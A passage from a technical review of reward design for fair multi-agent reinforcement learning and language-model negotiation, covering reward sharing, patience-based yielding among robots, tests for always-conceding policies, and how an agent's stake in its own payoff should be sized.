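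Kong and colleagues proposed a different agent, LASE, which pays others for being useful to it. At each step agent $i$ gives a fraction $w_{ij}$ of its reward to agent $j$ and keeps the rest:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_j}\hat\pi_j(a'_j)\,Q_i(\mathbf{a}_{-j}, a'_j)}{(N-1)\,(\max Q_i - \min Q_i)}.$$

Here $Q_i(\mathbf{a})$ is the return that agent $i$ expects after everyone's actual actions. The sum averages this return over the actions $i$ predicted for $j$, given by $\hat\pi_j$, with everyone else's actions unchanged. The maximum and minimum are over $j$'s possible actions. Agent $j$ therefore receives a gift when its action is better for $i$ than $i$ expected, and the gift is at most $1/(N-1)$ of $i$'s reward. LASE sets negative values to zero, so $i$ never takes reward from the others.

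One LASE agent placed with three selfish agents raised the group's total about as much as the self-sacrificing agent had, but here one of the selfish agents learned to clean, and the LASE agent collected apples with the other two. In a separate test with scripted partners, LASE gave more to a partner that always cleaned than to one that always collected apples. A partner that exploits a LASE agent thus loses that agent's gifts, although in a group of four a LASE agent can give a cleaner at most a third of its own reward.

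Kong and colleagues also tested groups of four agents of the same kind, measuring equality as one minus the Gini index. In the group trained on total payoff, two agents earned nothing and equality was about 0.50, almost exactly the score when two agents have equal shares and two have none (own arithmetic). The LASE group scored about 0.80 but earned a lower total payoff.

The difference between 0.50 and 0.80 overstates the importance of the gifts. A single agent did all the cleaning in the LASE group too, and it ate no apples. If the other three had eaten equal amounts, equality before any gifts would have been 0.75, the highest possible score when one agent in four has nothing. Much of the advantage over the other group could therefore come from having one agent without apples instead of two (own arithmetic). The individual results come from one random seed because the division of labour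 differed between runs.

Another problem is that the gifts change the reward an agent trains on, not the number of apples it eats. The cleaner gets paid if the reward represents money that the agents can transfer. But if the reward is only a training signal, the cleaner still ends up with nothing, and its owner might reasonably object.

### Lazy agents

Training on a shared total can also produce an agent that does too little. Each agent has to work out how much of the group's result was due to its own action, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Suppose an agent's useful action adds one point to the total, while each other agent's exploration adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of one. With nine other agents, the combined noise has a standard deviation of three, so the agent needs about nine times as many trials to detect its contribution as it would with one other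 agent (own arithmetic). An agent that cannot detect its contribution may never learn to make one, yet it still receives the reward for the others' work. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, 2018) groups this lazy-agent problem with credit assignment.

The self-sacrificing cleaner is the opposite of the lazy agent. It does too much and gets nothing, but the group's total may already be at its maximum. A lazy agent lowers the total, so the training reward would rise if it started to work. One can tell the two cases apart by forcing the idle agent to contribute, or the overworked one to share its work, and checking whether the total rises (own reasoning).

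Kong and colleagues report laziness among agents trained on the group's total reward in a hunting game. An agent could catch a hare alone for one point, or join at least one other agent to catch a stag for ten points, split between the hunters. After a successful hunt, an agent left the game. Agents trained on the group's total did worse than the LASE agents, which nearly reached the maximum of 20 points. Kong and colleagues explain that agents who hunted early missed the group reward from later hunts, so agents tended to wait until the last few steps, when it was often too late to find a partner.

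The failure to assign credit is only part of the problem. Under the reward as described, waiting could increase an agent's total reward, because the reward stopped when the agent left. Continuing to reward departed agents until the end of the episode would remove that incentive, but it would not make an agent's own contribution easier to detect (own reasoning).

### Stopping for whoever has waited longer

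Making the decision to yield depend on who yielded before remedies both mutual yielding and permanent sacrifice. Asano, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Filter for Fair-Delay Multi-Robot Navigation*, built this into a reward for robots that cross a crowded floor. They define a robot's delay as its travel time minus the time it would have needed with no other robots in its way, and measure unfairness as the variance of the delays.

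A robot does not know its final delay until it arrives, so it keeps a running estimate, called patience. At every step it compares the value of the action it would have taken alone with the value of the action it actually took, and adds the difference to its patience score $\rho_i$. Robots share these scores with their neighbours. Each robot then has two learned parts. One part steers, and trains on a reward of 3 for reaching the goal, −10 for a crash and −0.1 for every step. The other decides only whether the robot may move or must stop. When it stops the robot, it receives

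$$\alpha\,\frac{\sum_j(\rho_j - \rho_i)\,\xi_j}{\sum_j\rho_j} - \beta\,\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j\rho_j},$$

where the sums run over the neighbours and $\xi_j$ is how much better neighbour $j$'s action became because some robots held still. When it lets the robot move, it receives zero. Asano and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$ (this $\beta$ is a penalty for stopping, not Kumar and Yeoh's fairness weight).

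If two robots have patience scores of 2 and 10 and $\xi = 1$, the robot with the score of 2 earns 0.38 by stopping, while the other would lose 2.5. Only one of them has a reason to stop, so the reward does not encourage mutual yielding. After enough waiting, the scores and roles reverse, which prevents permanent sacrifice. If both scores are 5, either robot would lose 0.1 by stopping, so neither has a reason to yield under this reward, and the steering part has to avoid the collision (own arithmetic).

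Asano and colleagues tested groups of 8, 12 and 16 robots among 25 or 50 obstacles. The robots started either at random positions or in the corners of the map, with their goals diagonally opposite. Each method was trained five times, and each trained policy was tested on 100 new episodes. An episode counted as successful only if every robot reached its goal within the time limit without a collision.

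The full method had a lower variance of delays than the steering part alone in ten of the twelve settings and a higher success rate in nine. The improvement was clearest for 12 robots starting in the corners among 25 obstacles, where the variance fell from 134 to 75, the mean delay fell from 25.2 to 19.5 steps, and the success rate rose from 78% to 86%. With 16 robots and 50 obstacles, only 9% of episodes starting from the corners succeeded. Asano and colleagues note that when robots crowd into a small area, holding still does little to open a path for the others.

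They also adapted FEN, Jiang and Lu's hierarchical method, to the same task. With eight robots starting in the corners among 25 obstacles, FEN had a variance of 38, compared with 85 for the patience method, but it succeeded in only 74% of episodes, compared with 94%. The variance covers only successful episodes, which are probably easier, so a method that often fails can look fairer than it is.

One variation comes close to a direct test of permanent sacrifice. In the setting with 12 robots and 25 obstacles, Asano and colleagues replaced the patience scores with fixed numbers, so the same robots always had priority. The success rate dropped from 86% to 63%. Among successful episodes, the mean delay fell from 19.5 steps to 16.4, but the variance rose from 75 to 86.

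## How degenerate policies are detected

An always-concede policy reaches a deal in every negotiation, so a high agreement rate does not rule it out. A designer has to examine the terms of the deals, how the agent responds to bad offers, and what changes when the partner or the reward changes. It uses the fewest resources to check the training records first, then test the frozen policy (the agent with learning switched off), and only then start new training runs.

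### High agreement rates and poor deals

*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models negotiating job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options each, so the 3,125 possible deals were few enough to check each for Pareto efficiency. The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7% of their deals were Pareto efficient. These percentages are consistent with one efficient deal out of 154 (own arithmetic).

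A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would be efficient only 1.1% of the time, so the size of the loss is more informative than the share of efficient deals. The agents' average deal left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed, only slightly better than the 24.1% for random acceptable deals. Each negotiation also had one issue on which both sides wanted the same setting. The agents failed to choose that setting in 76.6% of deals, about the rate expected by chance.

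In *Sharing the Road* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026), one copy of the language model Gemma 3 12B bargained for autonomous vehicles and another for human-driven ones. Each claimed a share of the road, and they reached a deal as soon as the two claims added up to no more than the whole. Neither side got any unclaimed part. When both agents were prompted to seek a fair division, 99.26% of 135 negotiations ended in agreement, but 72.59% were efficient, meaning that the claims covered more than a set minimum of the road. When both were prompted to take as much as possible, 31.85% ended in agreement, but 97.67% of those deals were efficient.

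The two efficiency figures have different denominators. The fair pair reached 98 efficient deals in 135 negotiations and the aggressive pair reached 42, so the fair pair did better overall, even though about a quarter of its deals left too much road unused (own arithmetic).

The agents in both studies followed prompts and were not trained on a composite reward. The results therefore show that agreement and efficiency can diverge, but not that a composite reward causes them to.

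*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with AgenticPay, a set of 160 shopping, delivery, ride and rental negotiations for prompted agents. Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations timed out, depending on the model, but the average deal left 33% to 43% of the possible joint surplus unclaimed. At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both fair and close to efficient.

AgenticPay's main score is a composite. A valid first-round deal earns 20 points plus up to 80 for quality, defined as four times the product of the two sides' shares of the maximum surplus. If one side gets everything, the product is zero, but the deal still earns 20 points, while a failed negotiation earns about −2.6 (own arithmetic). This score is a reasonable way to grade agents, but as a training reward it would favour giving everything away over walking out.

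### Separating the number of deals from their quality

TERMS-Bench keeps the two apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 language models haggle over a price with a simulated counterpart whose limit and decision rule the researchers knew. Suppose a deal is possible in $N$ negotiations and the agent reaches one in $M$ of them. If $u_i$ is its gain in negotiation $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the distance between the two sides' limits, then

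$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{u_i}{\Delta_i}}_{\text{surplus efficiency}} = \underbrace{\frac{M}{N}}_{\text{agreement rate}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{deals}}\frac{u_i}{\Delta_i}}_{\text{quality of agreed deals}}.$$

The identity holds because failed talks earn zero.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Quality of agreed deals | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
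| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Script that concedes 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

The script gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer, whatever the counterpart does. It still matches the highest agreement rate of any model.

The identity measures only the agent's own gain. For a designer who wants equal sharing, the ideal quality is 0.5, so Doubao's 0.523 would be better than Claude's 0.699. But an agent could also average 0.5 by giving everything away in half its deals and taking everything in the rest, so the designer needs to see the whole distribution of quality across deals (own reasoning).

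### Plot every reward term and every agent's payoff

The combined reward can stay almost level while one of its terms rises and another falls. Plotting each term and each agent's payoff separately reveals several failures without extra experiments. The table lists the patterns to expect when the efficiency term measures total payoff (own reasoning).

| Failure | Efficiency term | Fairness term | Agents' payoffs |
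|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding to a selfish partner | Stays high | Falls | One falls towards zero as the other rises |
| Levelling down | Falls | Rises | The highest falls and the lowest does not rise |
| Mutual yielding | Falls | Rises | The higher falls by more than the lower rises |
| Permanent self-sacrifice | Stays high | Stays low | The same agent is always behind |
| Conceding in self-play | Stays high | Stays high | Equal and high |

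The last row shows the main limitation, since in self-play an always-concede policy produces the same curves as a good one. Averaging over several training runs can also hide a self-sacrificing agent if a different agent does the work in each run. One remedy is to sort the agents by payoff within each run before averaging.

### Test whether acceptance depends on the offer

Suppose B trained in the ten-unit game with no reward for its own share, an efficiency weight of 1, a fairness weight of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 per round. In 1,000 games of self-play, it agrees to five units every time, so its agreement rate is 100%. The designer then freezes B and scripts A to open with each offer from zero to ten units 100 times. If B refuses, A will accept an even split in the next round.

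The table shows the share of opening offers that B and two other agents accept. One of the others has B's reward but with a fairness weight of 0.3, and the other trained only on its own payoff. The figures come from the earlier concession calculation and assume that each agent learned its best policy (own arithmetic).

| Agent | 0–2 units | 3–4 units | 5 units | 6–7 units | 8–10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
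| B (no stake, fairness weight 0.1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No stake, fairness weight 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Own payoff only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three agents have a 100% agreement rate against a partner that always opens with five units. B's flat curve identifies it as the always-concede policy. It accepts zero units even though it would have received five a round later by refusing. The offers should cover the full range because only offers above five units reveal that the second agent has no stake.

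A hundred trials per offer are enough here. If B accepts all 100 offers of one unit, we can be 95% confident that its true acceptance rate for that offer is at least 97% (own calculation).

The timing of the offer matters more than the number of trials. In the last round, an agent that refuses gets nothing, so even a selfish agent should accept one unit, and a flat curve over positive offers does not indicate a fault. The designer can make the last round informative by giving B an outside option worth three units. B should then refuse anything less, regardless of what it expects from its partner.

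For language models, the test should also hold the price fixed and vary the wording. In TERMS-Bench, the simulated counterpart sets its price before a language model writes the accompanying message. All 13 models captured less surplus, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, when the messages revealed the counterpart's attitude than when they were neutral. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friendly messages that drew excessive concessions and aggressive ones that disrupted the agents' behavior.

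*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports a healthy result. Three copies of a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters represented three groups. One copy chose a plan, all three voted, and a single no vote left every group with its fallback payoff. The voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone. Under each of the other 83 plans, one group would have lost points, and its representative always voted no.

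That test was fairly easy, because each voter saw its own payoff under the plan next to its fallback. Ali had also screened the model beforehand, partly on whether it rejected six losing offers. But the experiment shows that a low agreement rate can also mislead. With the standard display, only 6 of 60 games ended in a deal, although in all 60 the group at risk had asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The voters were selective, but the low rate was due to the copy of the model that chose the plans. When that copy could see how many groups each plan would help, deals rose to 31 of 60.

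### Measure what the agent gets for its concessions

An agent can also give everything away through its own counter-offers, which an acceptance curve does not capture. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, score each new offer with a pair of measures. They used them on prompted agents that negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The concession to the partner is

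$$c_{T+1} = \sum_{f\in\mathcal{M}_{T+1}} \max(0,\, d_f\,\Delta_f),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{T+1}$ is the set of terms the agent mentions when it reasons about its partner's wishes. For each term $f$, $d_f$ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the agent believes its partner wants more or less of it, and $\Delta_f$ is the change in the agent's offer since its previous turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's own gain is

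$$g_{T+1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k,$$

where the sum covers the $K$ terms that matter most to the agent and $\theta_k$ is its weight on each.

Suppose a seller that cares most about a high price and a large down payment cuts the price by 0.2 because it believes the buyer wants a lower one, so $c = 0.2$. If it asks for nothing in return, $g = (-0.2+0)/2 = -0.1$. If it also raises the down payment by 0.4, $g = (-0.2+0.4)/2 = +0.1$. The concession is the same in both cases, but the seller gets something for it only in the second (own arithmetic).

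When agents made a concession, their own gain on that turn was typically near zero or negative. They knew what their partners wanted but did not use it to trade. Telling the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average result by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, on a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. Another experiment required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Individual turns then looked more strategic, but the deals were no closer to efficient, so a transcript full of proposed trades is weak evidence of good bargaining.

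The two measures also have limits. When price is the only term, the agent loses exactly what it concedes to the partner, so $g$ is always $-c$ and adds no information. The own-gain formula gives the agent's top priorities equal weight, so a gain on the fifth priority can cancel an equal loss on the first. An agent without readable reasoning has no stated beliefs, so the designer would have to use the partner's true preferences instead (own reasoning).

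### Include cases where no deal is right

Only negotiations with no zone of possible agreement can show whether an agent walks away when it should. In TERMS-Bench, these made up 600 of the 1,800 negotiations each agent played. An agent that always accepts the first offer would close a deal in all 600. Twelve of the 13 models closed none, and Qwen3.6-Plus closed one (calculated here from its 0.17% rate).

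A low rate of false agreement means little on its own, since an agent that refuses everything also scores zero. GPT-4o-mini made no false agreements but reached a deal in only about half of the negotiations where one was possible. The rate also misses offers that break an agent's own limit but don't lead to a deal. GLM-5.1 sometimes made such offers when no deal was possible, so a designer should record every offer that breaks the limit. TERMS-Bench also records how often an agent recognises that no deal is possible and leaves, rather than letting the time run out.

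The gap between the two limits should vary, because a small gap is harder to distinguish from a narrow zone of agreement. An agent that handles all of these cases correctly may still concede too much above its limit. Zhang and colleagues describe Doubao as quick to compromise when a deal was possible and disciplined when it was not.

### Change the partner, then train one

An always-concede policy gets whatever its partner leaves it. When splitting ten units, it would earn 1 against a stubborn partner that keeps nine, 5 against a fair one that keeps five, and 8 against a generous one that keeps two, with a perfect agreement rate. An agent trained on its own payoff would earn nearly the same against partners this rigid. A partner that bluffs, demanding nine units but settling for five after one refusal, distinguishes the two agents better, because the always-concede agent earns one unit and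 the agent trained on its own payoff earns five (own reasoning).

The generous partner instead exposes agents that refuse to end up with more than their partner. The partner's strength also matters. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 negotiation games between over 30 language models and finds that more capable agents extract more surplus from weaker ones. A policy that performs adequately against a weak partner may therefore still collapse against a strong one.

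Scripted partners reveal only the weaknesses that the designer thought of. To look for others, the designer can freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it, using the opponent's own payoff as the reward. Against B, this opponent should learn to demand all ten units. The selfish negotiator that exploited the fair agents in Deal or No Deal had learned its demands from a different partner, so one trained directly against a fair agent might have done even better.

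The weakness is real if the exploiter gains a lot, but a small gain could mean either that the policy is robust or that the exploiter learned badly. Running the same training first on a policy with a known weakness helps distinguish the two. An exploiter also can't detect levelling down, because destroying payoff leaves nothing for it to take (own reasoning).

### Compare a whole population of policies

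Cross-play with a few partners doesn't determine how much weight each partner should get. An empirical meta-game sets these weights by treating whole policies as moves in a larger game. The designer runs every pair of policies together many times, records the average payoffs in a table and looks for an equilibrium, which may be a mix of several policies.

In the ten-unit game, a conceder policy offers five units and accepts anything, a fair policy offers five and refuses less than five, and a tough policy demands nine and refuses less than nine. The table below shows what the policy in each row earns against the policy in each column, ignoring the cost of delay (own arithmetic).

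| | Conceder | Fair | Tough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Fair | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tough | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A population of conceders is unstable because a tough newcomer would earn nine. A population of fair agents is stable, and so is a mix of 20% conceders and 80% tough agents, in which both types earn 1.8 on average. A fair agent in that mix would earn only 1.0, so its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the equilibrium payoff, is 0.8. The conceder has zero regret in that mix and also among fair agents, where it earns five like everyone else. Ranking policies by regret alone would therefore never flag the conceder, although the table shows that a tough partner takes nine units from it.

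Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, built a meta-game from nine language-model variants, plus scripted agents and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Besides regret, they measured total welfare and envy-freeness, meaning that neither side would prefer the other's share. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best balance of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid script called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

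A meta-game's conclusions hold only for the policies in it. Without the tough policy in the example, the conceder and the fair policy would be indistinguishable. Adding a trained exploiter to the population is one way to reduce the risk of missing such a difference.

### Remove one term at a time and sweep the weights

The tests so far can show that a policy is degenerate, but not which part of the reward is responsible. To find out, the designer has to retrain the agent without each term in turn. B still accepts every offer when trained without the fairness term, but refuses everything except an even split when trained without the efficiency term. The efficiency term, which rewards closing a deal, therefore makes B concede. We calculated these results ourselves, using the same discount of 0.9.

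Sweeping the fairness weight shows how close a reward is to a threshold where behaviour changes. B stops accepting the worst offer once its fairness weight passes 0.111, so a sweep over 0, 0.5 and 1 would show that its behaviour changes but not where. Small weights need closer spacing. The sweep also needs more than one partner, since the threshold is higher against a selfish one. The runs should be compared by the agents' payoffs, because a larger fairness weight raises the training reward for an even split without any change in behaviour.

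Removing terms one at a time can miss interactions between them. The road-sharing study provides an example, although it varied prompts rather than rewards. When only the agent for human-driven vehicles was fair, giving both agents background knowledge about traffic lowered the agreement rate from 70.37% to 54.81%. When both agents were fair, the same knowledge left agreement almost unchanged and raised the share of efficient negotiations from 56.30% to 72.59%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that in the first case the fair agent used its knowledge of safety margins to justify claiming more road.

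Each version of the reward also needs several training runs, because one run is not enough to distinguish a term's effect from chance. As a result, this step requires the most computation in the procedure.

### Compare with the untrained model

A language model may concede too much before anyone trains it to negotiate. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then repeated their games with language models that had no training on the task. With three colours, people captured 59% of the maximum surplus and GPT-4o captured 62%. But the models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. They also proposed trades that would lose them money more often than people did.

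Each kind of agent played only with its own kind, so the study does not show how much these habits would worsen an agent's results against a tougher partner. The models also date from May 2024. The researchers suggest that the habits may come from training on cooperative dialogue, a general tendency towards caution, or an aversion to unequal outcomes, but they did not test these explanations.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that compared language models with people in strategic games. The models were consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium play than people. These tendencies can conflict. In a one-shot ultimatum game, equilibrium play means accepting any positive offer, while a fair-minded responder would refuse a low one. So the general pattern cannot replace testing the particular model (own reasoning).

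The designer should run the same acceptance test before and after training, and attribute only the difference to the reward. If a model already accepted 90% of one-unit offers and now accepts all of them, training accounts for ten percentage points. When training has several stages, the designer should repeat the test after each one. In the 14-billion-parameter buyer that Bergemann and colleagues trained, reinforcement learning undid the effects of imitation, so if they compared only the first and last tests, it would look as though training did nothing.

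For a small network that starts from random behaviour, a network of the same design trained only on its own payoff is a better baseline than the untrained version, which is no use for comparison (own reasoning).

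## Giving each agent a stake in its own payoff

An agent that accepts every offer does so because its reward does not depend on its own payoff. The obvious fix is to add an own-payoff term, which grows with the agent's share. If the term is too small, the agent still gives everything away, and if it is too large, the agent would rather take everything than split equally.

### How large the stake must be

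Take the reward from the concession condition, in which B receives $w_E$ for any deal and $w_F F$ for its evenness, and add $w_S$ times B's share of the ten units, counted from 0 to 1. Each round of delay still multiplies the reward by $d$, and A will still accept an equal split in the next round. (All the calculations in this subsection are own arithmetic.)

If A offers nothing, B earns $w_E$ by accepting, because its share is zero. If it refuses and then gets an equal split, it earns $d(w_E + w_F + w_S/2)$. B therefore refuses the worst offer when

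$$w_S > 2(k - w_F), \quad\text{where}\quad k = \frac{w_E(1-d)}{d}.$$

Here $k$ is the fairness weight above which B would refuse even without a stake.

The upper limit on $w_S$ comes from comparing two deals in the same round. Taking all ten units earns B $w_E + w_S$, while an equal split earns it $w_E + w_F + w_S/2$, so B prefers the equal split as long as $w_S < 2w_F$. The same limit applies to every split in between, because each unit B takes above five lowers its fairness term by $0.2w_F$ and raises its own-payoff term by $0.1w_S$.

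With $w_E = 1$ and $d = 0.9$, $k$ is 0.111. If the fairness weight $w_F$ is 0.08, any $w_S$ between about 0.062 and 0.16 works. If $w_F$ is 0.05, no $w_S$ works, because the lower limit (0.122) is above the upper limit (0.1). A workable range exists only if $w_F$ is more than half of $k$. Adding a stake can therefore halve the fairness weight the designer needs, but the reward still needs a fairness term.

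These limits apply only to an offer of zero. With $w_F = 0.08$ and $w_S = 0.1$, B refuses zero units but still accepts one, because accepting one earns 1.026 now and an equal split a round later would earn 1.017. For offers below half, a weight of $w_S$ on B's own share has the same effect as raising the fairness weight by $w_S/2$, so the thresholds from the earlier table of offers apply to $w_F + w_S/2$.

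| Highest offer B should refuse | $w_F + w_S/2$ must exceed | Workable $w_S$ if $w_F = 0.08$ | Workable $w_S$ if $w_F = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.111 | 0.062 to 0.16 | anything below 0.4 |
| 1 unit | 0.143 | 0.126 to 0.16 | anything below 0.4 |
| 2 units | 0.2 | none | 0 to 0.4 |
| 3 units | 0.333 | none | 0.267 to 0.4 |
| 4 units | 1 | none | none |

The stake also corrects the odd behaviour of the agent with a fairness weight of 0.3, which without a stake refused eight units as firmly as two. With $w_S = 0.4$, that agent refuses three units or fewer and accepts four or more.

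A selfish partner makes the range much harder to reach. If A demands nine units because it expects B to give in, the threshold for $w_F + w_S/2$ rises from 0.111 to 0.556. With $w_F = 0.08$, B would need $w_S$ above 0.95, about six times the upper limit. No value of $w_S$ works against this partner unless $w_F$ is above 0.278.

If the designer counts B's payoff in units instead of as a share, they must divide every value of $w_S$ above by ten.

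### The largest share an agent can keep

When agents use a common resource instead of dividing a fixed amount, a large stake can also destroy the resource, because each agent gains by taking more than its share. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how large the stake can be before this happens. In their scheme, each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent $i$ trains on

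$$R'_i = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

This reward has an efficiency term and an own-payoff term but no fairness term. It equals the group's total reward times $(1-s)/(n-1)$, plus the agent's own reward times $(sn-1)/(n-1)$ (own arithmetic). When $s = 1$, each agent trains only on its own reward. When $s = 1/n$, the own-payoff term is zero and every agent trains on the group's average reward.

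The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest $s$ at which every agent does better by cooperating than by defecting. It is at least $1/n$ because cooperating always raises the group's total reward in a social dilemma, as Willis and colleagues define it. It is at most 1 because an agent can keep no more than its whole reward. A high level means that agents need to share only a little of their reward to make cooperating the better choice, while a level near $1/n$ means that they must care about the others almost as much as about themselves.

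For simple games, one can calculate the level directly. Suppose each of $n$ players has a dollar and can pay it into a fund, which multiplies it by $k$ and divides the result equally among everyone. After players exchange rewards, contributing changes a player's reward by $k/n - s$, so players contribute only if $s$ is below $k/n$. If the fund doubles the money, four players can each keep up to half of their own rewards, but ten players can each keep only up to a fifth (own arithmetic, simplified from an example by Willis and colleagues). An earlier paper by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) covers one-shot games like this one. In its method, agents can also pass different fractions of their rewards to different partners, which can make cooperation easier in some groups.

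Estimating the level $s^*$ in games with many steps requires training agents. Willis and colleagues did this in three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. They started with one selfish agent and added others until the game was full. They then lowered $s$ in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each value, and repeated the whole process with five random seeds. They estimated $s^*$ as the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total they found. The test is demanding because it starts from selfish policies. If agents that already overharvest learn to cooperate at some $s$, agents trained from most other starting points probably would too.

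Two of the games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, are seven-agent versions of the apple games in which Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt. The table shows the group's average total reward at the values of $s$ around the estimates.

| Game | $s = 0.33$ | $s = 0.29$ | $s = 0.25$ | $s = 0.22$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Clean Up | 3,646 | 4,173 | 4,613 | 4,289 |

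The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest, and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The other six agents divide the rest, so an agent at the lower end of these ranges counts its own apple 2.5 times as much as another agent's in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up.

The difference between the two games is less certain than the separate ranges suggest. In Clean Up, the total at 0.29 was worse than the best total (p = 0.06), which counted as significant because Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate for Clean Up would have been the same as for Commons Harvest (own reasoning).

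In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing in all five runs, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed. An agent gets all of each apple it picks but shares the loss from slower regrowth with the others, so its share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which are worth one point to whoever eats them, and green ones, which are worth two points divided among all five. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green, although green looks like the generous choice. Exchanging rewards slightly lowered the group's total. Agents trained directly in the full game ate red mushrooms because the benefit of eating green arrives many steps later. A designer who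 saw this might have blamed the agents' selfish reward rather than their failure to learn that eating green was better for them.

Keeping a stake can also make learning easier. Willis and colleagues trained new groups starting from an agent that had only played the game alone. Selfish groups did not learn to cooperate. Groups trained on the group's average reward learned to cooperate, but groups trained at the self-interest level did best in both games. The researchers suggest that giving agents a larger stake in their own rewards may ease credit assignment and make them less likely to be lazy.

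The stake does not ensure that agents share the apples. In one recorded Clean Up run, an agent trained with exchanged rewards cleaned full-time and ate nothing. At $s = 0.25$, if the other six eat equally, the cleaner's training reward is 86% of theirs although its harvest is zero (own arithmetic). Under the self-interest level, cooperation is judged only by the group's total, so this outcome counts as a success. As with the gifts in LASE, the cleaner's owner benefits only if the agents actually transfer the rewards.

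### Learning one's own interest first

An agent can also learn the task from its own payoff, even if that payoff is not part of the final objective. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a method called SOTO. The agents maximise a welfare function of everyone's payoffs, such as the generalised Gini function, but training on this function alone makes credit assignment difficult.

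Each SOTO agent therefore has two networks. The self-oriented network learns to maximise the agent's own payoff and outputs a proposed probability for each action. The team-oriented network takes these probabilities, the agent's observations and estimates of its neighbours' payoffs as input, and learns to maximise the welfare function. It can copy the proposed probabilities when the agent is doing worse than its neighbours, and choose an action that leaves more for the others when the agent is ahead.

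To update the team-oriented network, each agent shares its advantage, an estimate of how much better its action turned out than expected. The method adds up these advantages, weighting each by how much the welfare function would rise if that agent's payoff rose slightly. With the generalised Gini function and the weights Zimmer and colleagues used, the poorest agent's advantage has a weight of 1/2, the next poorest's 1/4, and so on. With two agents, an action that lowers the richer one's payoff by a point and raises the poorer one's by a point therefore has a combined advantage of 0.25 (own arithmetic).

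At the start of training, an agent always acts on its self-oriented network. The probability of doing so falls steadily to zero by halfway through training, as the agent shifts to its team-oriented network. After that, only the team-oriented network learns.

Zimmer and colleagues tested SOTO on the ghost hunt that Jiang and Lu had used for FEN. With both the generalised Gini function and alpha-fairness, SOTO achieved a higher total payoff and less inequality than a single network trained on the same welfare function. With the Gini version, it also beat FEN on both measures. In a simulation of nine traffic lights, SOTO had the shortest total waiting times. FEN spread the waiting more evenly than lights that changed at random, but its total waiting time was the longest of any method.

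Two variations of the ghost hunt show what the self-oriented network contributes. In the first, Zimmer and colleagues replaced it with a random network that never learned, which gave the team-oriented network the same number of inputs but no useful information. The results were clearly worse, so the benefit came from what the self-oriented network had learned, not from the extra inputs. In the second, they finished training the self-oriented network before starting on the team-oriented one. Agents then needed more experience to reach the same results than they did with the gradual change.

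SOTO corrects a learning fault but cannot make up for a poorly chosen welfare function. It also assumes that all the agents cooperate in a system with one designer, such as a network of traffic lights. The self-oriented network doesn't protect an agent from an exploitative outsider, because the agent stops acting on it halfway through training (own reasoning).

### Language models trained on their own payoff

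Language models have the opposite problem, often conceding too much before any negotiation training. Two 2026 studies trained them with rewards for their own results and no fairness term. In the ten-unit game, such a reward is above the workable range, because the upper limit, $2w_F$, is zero without a fairness term. The studies therefore show only what a stake does by itself.

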